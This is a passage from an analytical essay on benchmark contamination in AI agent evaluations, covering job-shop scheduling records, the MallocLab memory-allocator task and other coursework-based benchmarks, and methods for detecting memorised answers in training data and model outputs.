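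Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in all three families, which we would also expect if it had written a good general method. Its gain was largest on ABZ, at 15.6 points, but that doesn't have to mean memorisation, since two of the five ABZ instances are small and easy to search. The quickest way to settle the question would be to read the winning program, because hundreds of stored numbers would be easy to spot.

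A wrong target can also push the score for a remembered schedule slightly below 100. According to ScheduleOpt, several sources list 665 as the record for abz8, although the optimum is 667. The error seems to have started as a typo. If a benchmark builder copied 665 into the evaluator, an agent that recited the optimal schedule would score 99.7 and appear to have narrowly missed the optimum.

### How ranking magnifies a little memory

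Frontier-Eng's headline metric averages each model's rank across tasks, so the effect of a remembered schedule depends on how close together the other models' scores are. On ABZ, only 2.8 points separated DeepSeek V3.2, in fourth place with 88.4, from Qwen3-coder-next, last of the nine models with 85.6.

If Qwen3-coder-next had memorised the optimal schedule for one of the five ABZ instances, instead of scoring its average on it, its family score would rise by 2.9 points to 88.5 and it would move from ninth place to fourth on that task. Gaining five places on one task changes a model's average rank over the 47 tasks by 0.11, which is more than the 0.09 gap between the top two models in the headline ranking.

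At the top, however, the ranking limits how much a model gains from reciting schedules. A model that recited all five would score 100 and take first place on ABZ, but a lead of a hundredth of a point over Claude Opus 4.6 would earn it the same rank.

Frontier-Eng also reports a second measure, the performance profile, which accounts for the margin by which one model beats another. For each task, Frontier-Eng subtracts the worst model's score from every score, adds 1, and divides the best adjusted score by each model's adjusted score. The profile shows how often each model comes within a given factor of the best adjusted score.

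This restores the margins, but on a rather odd scale. GPT-5.4's 91.2 on ABZ is only 5% below Claude Opus 4.6's 96.1. Subtracting the worst model's score leaves 6.6 and 11.5, so GPT-5.4 appears worse by a factor of 1.7 in the profile. A remembered solution would therefore also distort the profile, by an amount that depends on the worst model's score. For these three families, the raw scores are easier to interpret because 100 has a fixed meaning.

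### Beating the best-known value

A new record must involve some work that nobody had published. For example, the best-known value for ta41, one of Taillard's open instances, is 2,005. If an agent finds a schedule of 2,000, it can't have recalled a published schedule of that length, because there isn't one.

The reply is correct but applies to few of these tasks. Only 15 of the 105 instances lack a proved optimum, and none of the 15 is in the ABZ family. On ta41, the lower bound is 1,926, so the largest possible improvement is about 4%. Frontier-Eng also caps scores at 100, so an agent that beat the target would get the same score as one that matched it. A builder who wants records to count as evidence against recall therefore has to report the makespans themselves.

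The builder's choice of record list also matters. Coupvent des Graviers and colleagues give 2,006 as the known upper bound for ta41, while ScheduleOpt lists 2,005 and credits it to work from 2015. For ta40, ta42 and ta46, the "known" values in their 2025 paper are also one or two units worse than results that ScheduleOpt dates to 2014. An agent that had memorised one of those older schedules would appear to set a new record when measured against the paper's values.

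Records are hard to keep up to date because researchers keep improving them. Coupvent des Graviers and colleagues report lowering ta45 from 2,000 to 1,997, which is optimal, and ta26 from 1,645 to 1,643. They wrote a simple model for OR-Tools, a freely available collection of solvers, rather than inventing a new algorithm, and ran 48 parallel processes for up to 50,000 seconds, or almost 14 hours. They were surprised by how well it worked. A new record can therefore be mainly the result of more computing time.

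An agent could also start from a remembered schedule and improve it slightly. For example, it might recall a schedule of length 2,005 for ta41 and shorten it to 2,004 with a brief search. The record would be real, but nearly all of the schedule's quality would come from earlier researchers' work. A reader would need to see the whole run to distinguish this from a search that started from nothing. A first attempt at 2,005 suggests memory, whereas a gradual fall from 2,500 suggests that the agent really searched.

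### Rebuilding a system or changing the goal

Builders who want to borrow from public engineering work without borrowing its answers have tried at least two approaches.

*SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 101 tasks in Simulink, a program in which engineers model machines and controllers as connected blocks. The team collected working models from public examples, research papers and experts, then repaired each one, made its signals measurable and connected it to repeatable tests. Experts ran each rebuilt system, recorded how it behaved, and wrote a specification from which the agent must build its own model.

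The agent can't see the test conditions, the scoring rules or the example models that come with the software. Hiding the tests prevents an agent from tailoring its model to them, but it is less effective against an agent that remembers the original system. The experts derived the specification and the tests from how the reference system behaves, so a faithful copy should meet the specification and score well on the tests. The reference systems average 96 out of 100.

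The results suggest that there was no wholesale copying. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, averaged 42.9. Experts compared the structure of 95 of its models with the references and judged 39 closely matching, 43 partly similar and 13 distinct. The matching models scored somewhat higher on average than the distinct ones, 52.1 against 42.4. But among models that passed the basic engineering checks, the distinct ones did slightly better, with 61.2 against 59.8. Seven of the 39 matching models scored zero.

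This is weak evidence for or against memory, because a matching structure may come from recall or may just be the obvious way to build that system. It does suggest that remembering the layout of a public model isn't enough, since the details also have to be right.

*EngiWorld* is similar in this respect: its experts collect tasks from user guides, forums and textbooks and then construct the reference solutions themselves.

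*RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses existing tools for new goals. Four of its nine task families use public robot simulators and datasets, and the team designed the other five by hand. One family uses RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen for testing how well robots perform household tasks. An agent works in RoboCasa, then writes tools and a manual for other agents to use on tasks they haven't seen. Published RoboCasa results contain no such manual, so models had none to memorise when the benchmark appeared.

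In another family, the agent trains a controller that makes a humanoid robot follow recorded human movements. The recordings are public, and so are many training recipes, which a model may well remember. The final test varies the robot's dynamics, delays and sensor noise in ways the agent can't see in advance. A remembered recipe can still help, but the agent has to make it work under new conditions. Ma and colleagues also ban web search.

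The models' scores were closer together in training controllers than in operating robots directly. This is weak evidence of contamination from published recipes that every model knows, because the gaps were also small in mechanical design, where the team wrote all the tasks from scratch.

Changing the goal protects better against remembered solutions than rebuilding a known system does, because the new task has no earlier answer, but published results no longer apply. A robot's success rate in RoboCasa doesn't measure the value of a good manual, whereas in SimuVerity readers can at least compare the agents' 43 points with the references' 96.

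## Coursework as a source of tasks

University assignments are convenient benchmark tasks because they have clear instructions and are easy to mark. But teachers tend to reuse a good assignment for many years, and each year some students post their code online.

The main example is a set of programming labs from the textbook *Computer Systems: A Programmer's Perspective* (CS:APP), by Randal Bryant and David O'Hallaron of Carnegie Mellon University. Frontier-Eng's memory-allocator task, MallocLab, is one of these labs.

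### Why assignments make good tests

Carnegie Mellon University's *CS:APP Lab Overview* reports that the textbook's labs were refined over ten years on classes of 150 to 250 students. Each lab comes with a driver, a program that runs the student's code, checks it and returns a score. Students use the score to improve their code and run the driver again, so an agent can take a student's place with little adaptation.

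Students also find weaknesses in a test driver. *Sigcse2018*, a teacher's blog post about a conference talk by Brian Railing of Carnegie Mellon, describes how students did well on MallocLab by exploiting what they knew about the tests. For example, they knew that no request would exceed 100 MB, so they could use short offsets where a general allocator needs full 64-bit pointers. The university redesigned the lab to close such loopholes. A benchmark that uses the new version would include those fixes, but Frontier-Eng's description doesn't specify a version.

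Many assignments are also divided into stages, which makes partial progress visible. *LoopsBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes several pieces of coursework alongside segments of large software projects. One machine-learning assignment has 1,263 lines of code, divided into 20 units with dependencies up to 10 levels deep. A segment of Hadoop, a large data-processing system, has 533,000 lines and dependencies up to 16 levels deep. So coursework can test whether an agent builds correctly on its own earlier work without requiring it to read a large codebase.

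Average student scores are a poor baseline for agents when they include every submission. *ProjDevBench* (2026) lists such an average for each of its 20 programming projects. On "A+B Problem", a name that programming courses normally give to the exercise of adding two numbers, the average is 54 out of 100, probably because it includes students' broken drafts. An agent usually gets credit for its best or final attempt, so students' final scores would be a fairer comparison.

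### How the solutions become public

Virginia Tech's *Malloc Lab* (2024), USC's *Assignment 5* (2026) and Northwestern University's *Writing a Dynamic Storage Allocator* use almost the same words to encourage students to explore the design space creatively. The University of Washington's *Lab 5* (2026) calls the memory allocator a "classic implementation problem". A solution that a student posted years ago may therefore be close to what a course or benchmark requires today.

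Carnegie Mellon University's page for the textbook *Computer Systems* offers the lab handouts to anyone studying alone but gives solutions only to instructors. The university reviews requests for instructor accounts by hand.

Teachers also ask students to keep their work private. University of Washington instructors tell students in an operating-systems course not to post lab solutions on public sites such as GitHub. Virginia Tech warns that leaving a project publicly visible may violate its honour code. According to DePaul University's *Malloc Lab* page, the instructor will compare each submission with those of classmates, previous years and other universities, and with public code on GitHub, which suggests that public solutions are not rare.

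Public solutions to the CS:APP labs are easy to find. In a May 2025 snapshot from the software index Ecosyste.ms, a collection of solutions listed as *Computer Systems* had 214 stars (roughly, bookmarks) and 89 forks (copies in other users' accounts). Another collection in the index combines the original lab files with finished code and a written walkthrough. Three public repositories report MallocLab scores of 92, 98 and 100 out of 100, with the 100 reported by *ICS Malloc Lab, Peking University*. There seems to be no published count of all the public solutions, and a count would miss deleted repositories that are still in training data.

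Some students do follow the rules. *A Systems-Level Walkthrough of My 15-213 malloc Lab Allocator*, a post by a Carnegie Mellon student, explains the design in detail but withholds the full code and the test traces. A model trained on it could learn the method but not a finished answer.

### What a memory allocator does

The amount of memory a program needs often isn't known in advance, for instance because it depends on which file a user opens. While running, the program requests a block of a certain size from the memory allocator (`malloc`), and later returns the block (`free`) or changes its size (`realloc`). The allocator takes these blocks from a region called the heap, which it can extend. Blocks must not overlap, and a block in use must stay where it is because the program has stored its address.

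MallocLab's driver replays traces, which are lists of such requests, and measures two things. Utilisation, *U*, is the largest amount of memory the program had in use at any one time, divided by the size of the heap. Throughput, *T*, is the number of requests handled per second. Virginia Tech combines them as

$$P = wU + (1-w)\min\left(1, \frac{T}{T_{\text{opt}}}\right), \qquad w = 0.6$$

where *T*<sub>opt</sub> is the throughput of a well-optimised allocator. Because of the cap, a student can't make up for wasted memory with extreme speed.

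The simplest design is a bump allocator. It keeps a pointer to the end of the used memory, moves it forward at each request and never reuses freed memory. If a program requests and frees a 100-byte block 1,000 times, the program never uses more than 100 bytes at once, but the heap grows to 100,000 bytes, so utilisation is 0.1%. An allocator that reused the freed block would need only a little over 100 bytes.

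To reuse memory, the allocator has to find a free block that is large enough. With an implicit list, it reads each block's size from a small header and walks through all the blocks, used and free, until one fits. An explicit list links only the free blocks. Segregated free lists group free blocks by size range, so for a request of 100 bytes the allocator goes straight to blocks of about that size. Good allocators also coalesce (merge) neighbouring free blocks so that they can serve a larger request.

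As Zelenski notes in her course material, throughput is mostly about this search. Some invented but plausible figures show the effect on Virginia Tech's formula:

| Design | Utilisation | Speed relative to *T*<sub>opt</sub> | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bump allocator | 20% | 100% | 52 |
| Implicit list | 75% | 5% | 47 |
| Segregated lists | 90% | 100% | 94 |

Reusing memory can lower the score if the search is slow. Segregated lists do well because they recover wasted memory and keep the search short.

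However, scores from different versions of the lab are not comparable. DePaul University weights speed at 60% and utilisation at 40%, and Virginia Tech does the reverse. On DePaul's scale, segregated lists should earn about 60 points and the standard GNU allocator earns 84.

### From 28 to 97

Frontier-Eng starts the agent from a bump allocator that scores 28 out of 100. The score combines utilisation and throughput, with throughput capped at the level of the standard C library. Under Virginia Tech's weights, a bump allocator running at full speed would get 40 points for throughput alone, so Frontier-Eng probably uses different weights or penalises traces on which the heap runs out.

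In the case study, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97 with both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. With OpenEvolve, which favours large rewrites, it replaced the entire program with a segregated-list design in one step. gpt-oss-120b reached only 53 with OpenEvolve because its rewrites were buggy or too simple. It reached 86 with ShinkaEvolve's smaller steps, adding headers first, then coalescing, then size classes.

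Einsia AI concludes that a weaker model can cross a difficult threshold if the harness breaks the change into small pieces. This is plausible, and the 33-point difference is large, but it comes from one model on one task.

In the nine-model comparison, which used OpenEvolve, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96 and GLM-5 scored 86, while GPT-5.4 never got past the baseline of 28. GPT-5.4 had very likely learned about free lists, since it did very well on many of the other programming tasks. Its attempts probably failed for some other reason, such as bugs. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model has not seen the solutions.

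### Recalled code, textbook knowledge or design skill

There are at least three ways an agent could reach 97. It could reproduce a student's program from memory. It could know from textbooks that segregated lists work well and write its own version. Or it could work out a good design from the requirements and the scores, as somebody who had never taken the course would have to. These experiments would help to separate them:

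| Explanations to separate | Experiment | Result that favours the first | Result that favours the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled code or textbook knowledge | Compare the program with public solutions | The same odd constants, names or bugs | The same design in different code |
| Textbook knowledge or design skill | Change the requirements so that the standard design does poorly | The agent submits segregated lists anyway | The agent finds a design that fits |
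| Recalled code or design skill | Change details such as block alignment | Code that still follows the old rules | Code that follows the new ones |

The code comparison needs care because students often start from the same handout and copy the same small helper functions from the textbook, so two honest solutions can share many lines. Choices with no general justification are much more informative. For example, if a trace frees many 448-byte blocks and then requests 512-byte blocks, an allocator that rounds 448 up to 512 from the start can reuse all the freed blocks, but there is no reason to do this without knowing the trace. If an agent that had never seen the traces used that rounding in its first attempt, this would be strong evidence that it remembered a solution.

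For the second experiment, the specification could promise that programs always free their blocks in the reverse order of allocation. Segregated lists would then be needlessly complicated, because a bump allocator that moves its pointer back at each `free` would need no headers and no search. An agent that noticed this would have shown some design skill, even if it was applying an idea it had read about elsewhere.

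Changing the alignment is a weaker test, because a model that has memorized a program and can reason about how it works can adapt it. A sharp drop in the score would suggest rote recall, but a good score would not rule out memorization.

Frontier-Eng has published none of these comparisons for MallocLab, but its team examined the logged code, so comparing that code with public solutions would probably take little extra work. The existing evidence mostly suggests that the models used textbook knowledge rather than recalled code. gpt-oss-120b added features in roughly the order courses teach them, as we'd expect from a model that knew the method but struggled to implement it all at once. Claude's single-step rewrite fits both explanations about equally well, since an expert could also write the whole design in one go.

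A model could more plausibly recall an allocator from its training data than one of the job-shop schedules. Virginia Tech tells students that an efficient allocator takes only a few pages of code, and the training data may include many similar versions with explanations.

### When knowledge counts as competence

The courses distinguish fairly clearly between studying an existing design, which is part of the education, and submitting someone else's code, which is cheating. Virginia Tech's advice about the textbook's allocator is "Study, but do not use". DePaul University lets students take inspiration from the GNU allocator, but fails them in the course if they copy any line from another implementation.

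A benchmark can use a similar rule and count what a model remembers as competence if it would also help with a different allocator problem. Segregated lists meet this condition, because real allocators use them and they suit many kinds of program. Rounding 448-byte requests up to 512 bytes does not, because it helps only on particular traces. Virginia Tech makes such tricks less useful by also grading with the request sizes multiplied by 0.75 and 1.25.

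A complete remembered program is harder to classify, but it should count as contamination if the benchmark claims to measure engineering ability. Although an employer who needs a working allocator may not care whether the model composed it or recalled it, employers mostly need code that hundreds of students haven't already posted. Recalling a program is very weak evidence that a model can write such code.

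Teachers have found ways to let students prepare without giving away the answers. In another CS:APP lab, the binary bomb, each student analyses a different program to work out six secret strings, so students can learn the method from a classmate but can't reuse the classmate's strings.

*Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI* (2026) reports on three midterm exams in a physics course with more than 220 students. Each exam had seven problems drawn at random from banks of similar problems, which students could practise on for one to three weeks beforehand. Students could in principle have memorised every answer, but most people find it easier to learn the method. A language model can memorise far more than a student can, so drawing problems at random from a published bank would protect a benchmark much less.

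### Other benchmarks from labs, homework and exams

CSBench applies the same idea to 100 assignments from universities such as MIT, Berkeley and Stanford. Its website, *A Comprehensive Benchmark for Evaluating Project-Level System Construction in Computer Science* (2026), reports results for nine models. An agent gets up to 50 rounds of interaction and solves a task only if its code passes every test. The builders averaged the results over four runs:

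| Model | All 100 tasks | 48 systems tasks | 19 application tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 55.5% | 36.5% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.5% | 32.8% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.0% | 41.2% | 46.1% |

These models are no longer current, so their scores are weak evidence of what agents can do now, but they are more interesting as evidence about recall. Famous courses are the most likely to have public solutions, yet GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 37.5% of its runs on the operating-systems assignments. It evidently could not recite working solutions to most of them. One reason may be length, since the reference solutions change 902 lines on average, far more than a student needs for a basic allocator.

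GPT-5.2 did much better on data structures and algorithms, scoring 93.75%, or 15 successes in 16 runs, but that category has only four tasks. Short, standard algorithms are easier both to write and to remember, so the high score could reflect skill, recall or both.

CSBench's quality control includes an AI-assisted audit for leakage. The audit is part of preparing the tasks, so it probably checks for answers left in the files. The website doesn't report any test of whether the models had been trained on solutions.

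Exams and homework usually require an answer rather than a working system. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (Gabay, Maoz and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of questions built from exams at Tel Aviv University. *Classroom Final Exam* (2026) uses homework and exam problems from more than 20 scientific and technical fields, along with the instructors' solutions. Its builders chose problems that instructors had used repeatedly. Repeated use helps remove faulty questions, but it also gives students more chances to post the answers.

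*Classroom Final Exam* splits the instructors' solutions into steps and finds that models could often answer the intermediate questions but failed to carry correct results through a long solution. The models' solutions also tended to have more steps than the instructors'. This is mild evidence that the models were not reciting the official solutions, though a model could still have memorized a final answer and written its own steps to reach it.

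*The Lazy Student's Dream* (2025) tested ChatGPT on all the work from an undergraduate course in aerospace control systems at the University of Illinois, about 115 pieces ranging from automatically graded homework to written exams and large programming projects. Using a whole course avoids picking only the assignments that are easy to automate, but one course is a narrow basis for judging a model's ability in control engineering.

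sys-intelligence's *SysEduBench* pairs university exams on computer systems with programming labs, which agents complete in isolated environments and which the courses' original tests then grade. The pairing helps with one of the ambiguities in MallocLab. A model that answers exam questions about free lists but can't build an allocator has textbook knowledge without the skill to apply it. If it does well on both, the lab solution may still have come from memory. The project also keeps a private repository for exams and labs that instructors want to remain confidential, and a good result on those would be harder to explain by recall.

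## Contamination through training: what it is and how it is detected

Whether a recalled allocator makes a score misleading depends on what the score is supposed to measure. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) applies the same principle to benchmarks in general by defining contamination relative to the ability claimed, so the same training data can contaminate one claim about an agent but not another.

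Most detection methods look for exposure, meaning that the information was in the training data. But leaderboard readers need to know about inflation, which is when a score is higher than it would have been without that exposure.

### Four routes through the training data

Angulo and colleagues distinguish four types of contamination through training by what the leaked information is about. They treat answers that an agent finds during the test as a separate, fifth type.

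| Type | What the training data contained | Example with a borrowed task | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The benchmark's own task, in any wording | A copy of Frontier-Eng's task files | Keep the task private or filter it out of the training data |
| Derivative | The material from which somebody made the task | A paper that prints a design for the 2015 truss | Choose tasks whose answer is in no single source |
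| Temporal | An outcome that became known after the builder wrote the task | A better job-shop schedule, published later | Choose questions still open at the training cutoff |
| Distributional | Many tasks with the same pattern | Hundreds of allocators for similar assignments | Alter the tasks or generate new ones |

Keeping a benchmark private prevents only direct contamination. For a borrowed task, derivative contamination is usually the greater danger, because the benchmark's builder can't withdraw what other people have published about the original. If Einsia AI had never released Frontier-Eng and had run every test on its own machines, the truss design that Paknahad and colleagues printed would still be public, and so would the students' allocators.

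Borrowing also makes it harder to tell direct contamination from derivative contamination. Angulo and colleagues separate them by whether withholding the benchmark would have prevented the exposure. When a builder adopts a contest problem word for word, the exposure is derivative by this criterion, because the contest had already published the problem. But they also class any copy of a test item as direct, and the contest's own web page is such a copy. The first criterion seems more useful here, because a builder who applies it will see that keeping the benchmark secret can't prevent the exposure.

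Checking the published sources when writing a task doesn't prevent temporal contamination. A builder who borrowed the job-shop instance ta26 in 2024 couldn't have known about the better schedule that Coupvent des Graviers and colleagues reported in 2025, but a model with a later training cutoff could have learned their method from the paper.

Even a new task with no published answer can follow a familiar pattern. If a professor writes a fresh allocator assignment with new traces, a model that has seen hundreds of segregated-list allocators may do well without working anything out from the requirements. This distributional contamination is the hardest type to tell from ordinary learning, because much of expertise is recognising familiar kinds of problem. Angulo and colleagues suggest that testers choose, before scoring, changes that shouldn't matter to somebody with the claimed ability, such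 as different names or numbers, and then report scores on the original and changed versions. They treat a drop larger than chance would explain as evidence of contamination, but not proof.

### How consistently people can apply the scheme

Two coders who had no part in designing the scheme read 41 documents, a mixture of benchmark papers, outside evaluations and system cards (developers' reports on their own models). For each document they recorded how fully it reported eight things, including controls against each type of contamination. Angulo and colleagues measured the coders' agreement with a statistic called kappa:

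$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, with partial credit for near misses, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the 29 documents in the main round, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items, with a median of 0.21. When one coder recoded five documents, the new codes agreed with the old ones at 0.84, so carelessness probably isn't the main reason for the low figures.

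The zeros were for derivative and distributional contamination. The coders gave the same code to 79% of the documents on each, but hardly any document mentioned these types, so two people who marked "absent" every time would have agreed even more often. The scheme is therefore untested on these types, and the zeros don't show that it fails.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that the coders judged what the documents reported, and Angulo and colleagues have not yet tested whether independent people would assign a real leak to the same type. The four types suggest useful questions to ask about a borrowed task, but a count of "derivative" cases in the literature wouldn't mean much yet.

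### Searching the training data

The most direct way to detect exposure is to search the training data for benchmark tasks. Developers can do this, but outsiders can do it only for the few models whose data is public.

The simplest search looks for n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or word pieces. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search of all the models' training data for any 8-gram from 208 benchmarks. The developers removed the matching documents for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. At most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data matched. The developers acknowledge that the search can't find paraphrased or translated items.

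*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a more thorough search by NVIDIA. It reduces each training sample to its problem statement, then shortlists similar benchmark questions by shared n-grams and by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A language model then judges each shortlisted pair. To test the judge, the team made over 10,000 altered versions of benchmark questions and mixed them with unrelated ones. The judge caught 87.5% of the versions made from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 79.1% of those made from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with a single false alarm. The team removed 20,671 samples from the real data, which matched 6.0% of the questions in its 30 benchmarks.

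This is good work on direct contamination, but it covers only post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. NVIDIA's larger model had already trained on whole code repositories, their histories, and pairs of reported issues and fixes, which is the kind of material SWE-bench's tasks come from. Searching for the text of benchmark questions is also poorly suited to finding a solution that appears without its question, such as a student's memory allocator.

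In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much the usual filters miss. They searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3, covering all the post-training data and 1% of the rest. They were looking for semantic duplicates, which are training items that would teach a model to solve a test item despite different wording. They found duplicates for 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The best standard filter would have removed only 6.5% of the pairs of CodeForces problems and their duplicates.

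The evidence that the filters failed is more convincing than the percentages of duplicated problems. A problem counts as duplicated if the judge, again a language model, accepts just one of at least 100 candidate pairs. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, 100 unrelated pairs would produce at least one false match 63% of the time. The team had a stronger model recheck the matches, which should have removed many errors, but its description of the figures as lower bounds still seems too confident. One of the MBPP exercises is also to flatten a nested list, which most Python courses teach, so finding it in the training data is unsurprising.

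The same search also found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in Olmo 3's post-training data, even though the developers had run their own filter. They have since fixed the error.

### Looking for recalled Kaggle solutions

Another approach is to look for signs of exposure in a model's behavior, without examining the training data. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) tried three ways of doing this with the 75 Kaggle competitions in *MLE-bench*.

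They first measured how familiar each competition was to GPT-4o's base model, which is the model as it was before post-training. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it, and tends to assign higher probabilities to text it has seen. The familiarity of a document *d* with tokens *x*₁ to *x*<sub>T</sub> is the average:

$$F(d) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

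The team averaged this measure of familiarity over each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which are typically winners' accounts of their methods. If GPT-4o's scores depended on those accounts, it should have done better on the more familiar competitions, but the team found no correlation between familiarity and score.

Next, the team rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove the competition's name and every reference to Kaggle. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones. Finally, the team used Dolos, a program that detects copied source code, to compare the medal-winning code with the top 50 public notebooks from the same competition. A similarity above 60% would have disqualified the attempt, and the team found no plagiarism.

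Chan and colleagues conclude that contamination had minimal effects on their results. The conclusion was reasonable for GPT-4o, but the experiments could have missed quite a lot.

The rewriting experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. With standard errors of 0.6 and 1.0 points, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2.2 to 2.4 points. At the upper end, more than a quarter of GPT-4o's medals would have come from recognising the competition. An agent might also recognise a well-known competition from its data files, even when its description has been rewritten.

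The familiarity measure can also mislead because a post full of stock phrases gets a high average probability even if the model was never trained on it. And if the model had been trained on the winners' posts for nearly every competition, familiarity would vary too little to correlate with anything. Dolos compares code, so it can't detect an agent that recalls a winner's strategy and writes new code for it, a limitation Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

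GPT-4o may have been too weak to use what it remembered. It submitted valid predictions in only 55% of its attempts, so it might have failed to carry out a winning strategy even if it remembered one. A stronger model with the same memories could benefit far more, and Chan and colleagues don't claim that their result will hold for future models. There was also some sign of exposure, as GPT-4's base model could reproduce rows from the dataset of Kaggle's well-known Titanic competition after seeing the first few. The team screened out competitions whose data was popular outside Kaggle, but still calls contamination "a worry" in its slides for a 2025 conference, where it again reports no demonstrated effect.

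### Comparing an agent's work with the published answer

Later researchers repeated the plagiarism check on better agents. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) uses Dolos to compare an agent's code with 1,350 human solutions to 30 MLE-bench competitions. A pair was flagged only if both of its similarity scores exceeded the 95th percentile for pairs of human solutions. None of the 924,750 pairs met this criterion.

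The figure of 924,750 comparisons is less impressive than it sounds, because the team evidently compared each of 685 programs with all 1,350 human solutions, including those for the other 29 competitions. Finding no pairs above both thresholds is also odd. If the agent's code resembled human code as much as human solutions resemble one another, about 2,300 pairs would have passed both by chance, even if the two measures were unrelated. The agent seems to write in a different style from Kaggle's contestants, in which case Dolos might not detect a borrowed method. The same paper has a better argument: a single attempt at a full solution did worse than the agent's usual process of trial and error. An agent that was simply recalling a solution shouldn't need trial and error, although one that remembered only a strategy might.

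*MLE-STAR* (2025) checked for borrowed strategies more directly, by having Gemini 2.5 Pro compare an agent's final solutions with 25 top discussion posts. Gemini rated every solution sufficiently novel. But the posts came from only seven competitions, and apparently no one tested whether Gemini would recognise a disguised copy.

An agent's bug fix can closely match the public one without having been memorised, because a small fix may have only one sensible form. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of faults in distributed systems, compares 204 successful repairs with the public fixes. Of these, 44 shared no line with the public fix and 53 were strongly similar to it. The team read the agents' logs for all 53 and found no strong evidence of memorisation.

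*PatchBench* (2026) describes a matching fix that a simple text comparison would miss. A coding agent added the same boundary check as the original developer, in the same place and with the same return value, but with a different error message and an extra comment. The match does not establish that the agent remembered the fix, since a competent programmer would also add a boundary check. As with the allocators, shared unusual details would be much stronger evidence of memorization.

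### Questioning models about SWE-bench Verified

Testers can also prompt a model to find out what it has memorised. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5 questioned OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each task's description, tests and reference fix, and could change its approach over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its prompts.

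All three models reproduced the reference fix or details of the description for some tasks. The published examples vary in strength, however:

- Gemini received only a task's ID and a request for the text and the fix. It returned the correct change to a rule for usernames, in both of the places where Django, a popular web framework, needed it.
- GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. Most programmers could guess the fix from that. But its answer also covered a missing password, as the real fix does, and the hint didn't mention passwords.
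- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. The real fix deleted those lines, so they were in the public code before the fix, and an agent taking the test can read them there.

The last example proves that Claude had seen Astropy's code but shows little about whether it knew the answer. The Gemini example is convincing evidence of exposure, but we can't tell whether the model saw the benchmark itself. The task's ID contains the project's name and the number of the original code change, so the model could have learned the fix from GitHub.

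OpenAI doesn't publish how many tasks each model recalled, so it is hard to judge the scale of the problem. But it ran the same procedure on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where recall was much rarer and no model produced a complete fix word for word. This makes it less likely that GPT-5 was just leading capable models to good guesses.

The audit also contains some evidence of inflation. OpenAI had reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model often failed, and found that 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Some of the tests require details missing from the description. A model could hardly pass these tests by engineering alone, so they accidentally help to detect contamination. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter, and the model's written reasoning includes the fact that Django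 introduced such a parameter around version 4.1. Its success on this task clearly depended on knowledge of Django's later development.

### Models that recite the next question

An older test for exposure gives a model the first part of a benchmark question and checks whether it can complete the rest. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often models pass this test on problems they haven't seen, using AIME, an American mathematics contest. The 2026 contest took place after the release of all seven models in the study, so they can't have seen its problems. Given the first 80% of a problem, the models completed 6.2% of the 2026 problems exactly. Many AIME problems end with a stock phrase such as "Find m+n", which can be guessed without having seen the problem. Given 60% or less, the models completed none exactly.

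In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty by looking for test questions in the model's output that weren't in the prompt. They gave four base models a few solved examples and one test question, and let each model keep writing after its answer. A test item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer. Differences in capitalization and spacing didn't matter, but a paraphrase or an equivalent program didn't count.

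ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, together with their reference solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%. After answering problem 66, the ERNIE model wrote out the next four problems in order. It also kept a misspelling of "example" as "examble", which is evidence of memorization because reasoning about Python would not produce it.

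The strict rule makes a match hard to explain without leakage, except on WinoGrande. Its sentences come in pairs that differ by a single word, so a model given one can write the other. All four models "recited" 12.6% to 14.4% of it, including two that recited little else. Qin and colleagues rightly don't count this as leakage.

Because the test is strict, it misses a lot of contamination. HumanEval+ uses essentially the same problems as HumanEval, with more thorough tests and revised reference solutions. The ERNIE model reproduced only 6.1% of it, probably because it output the original solutions instead. A model can therefore have thoroughly memorized a set of problems and still appear almost uncontaminated.

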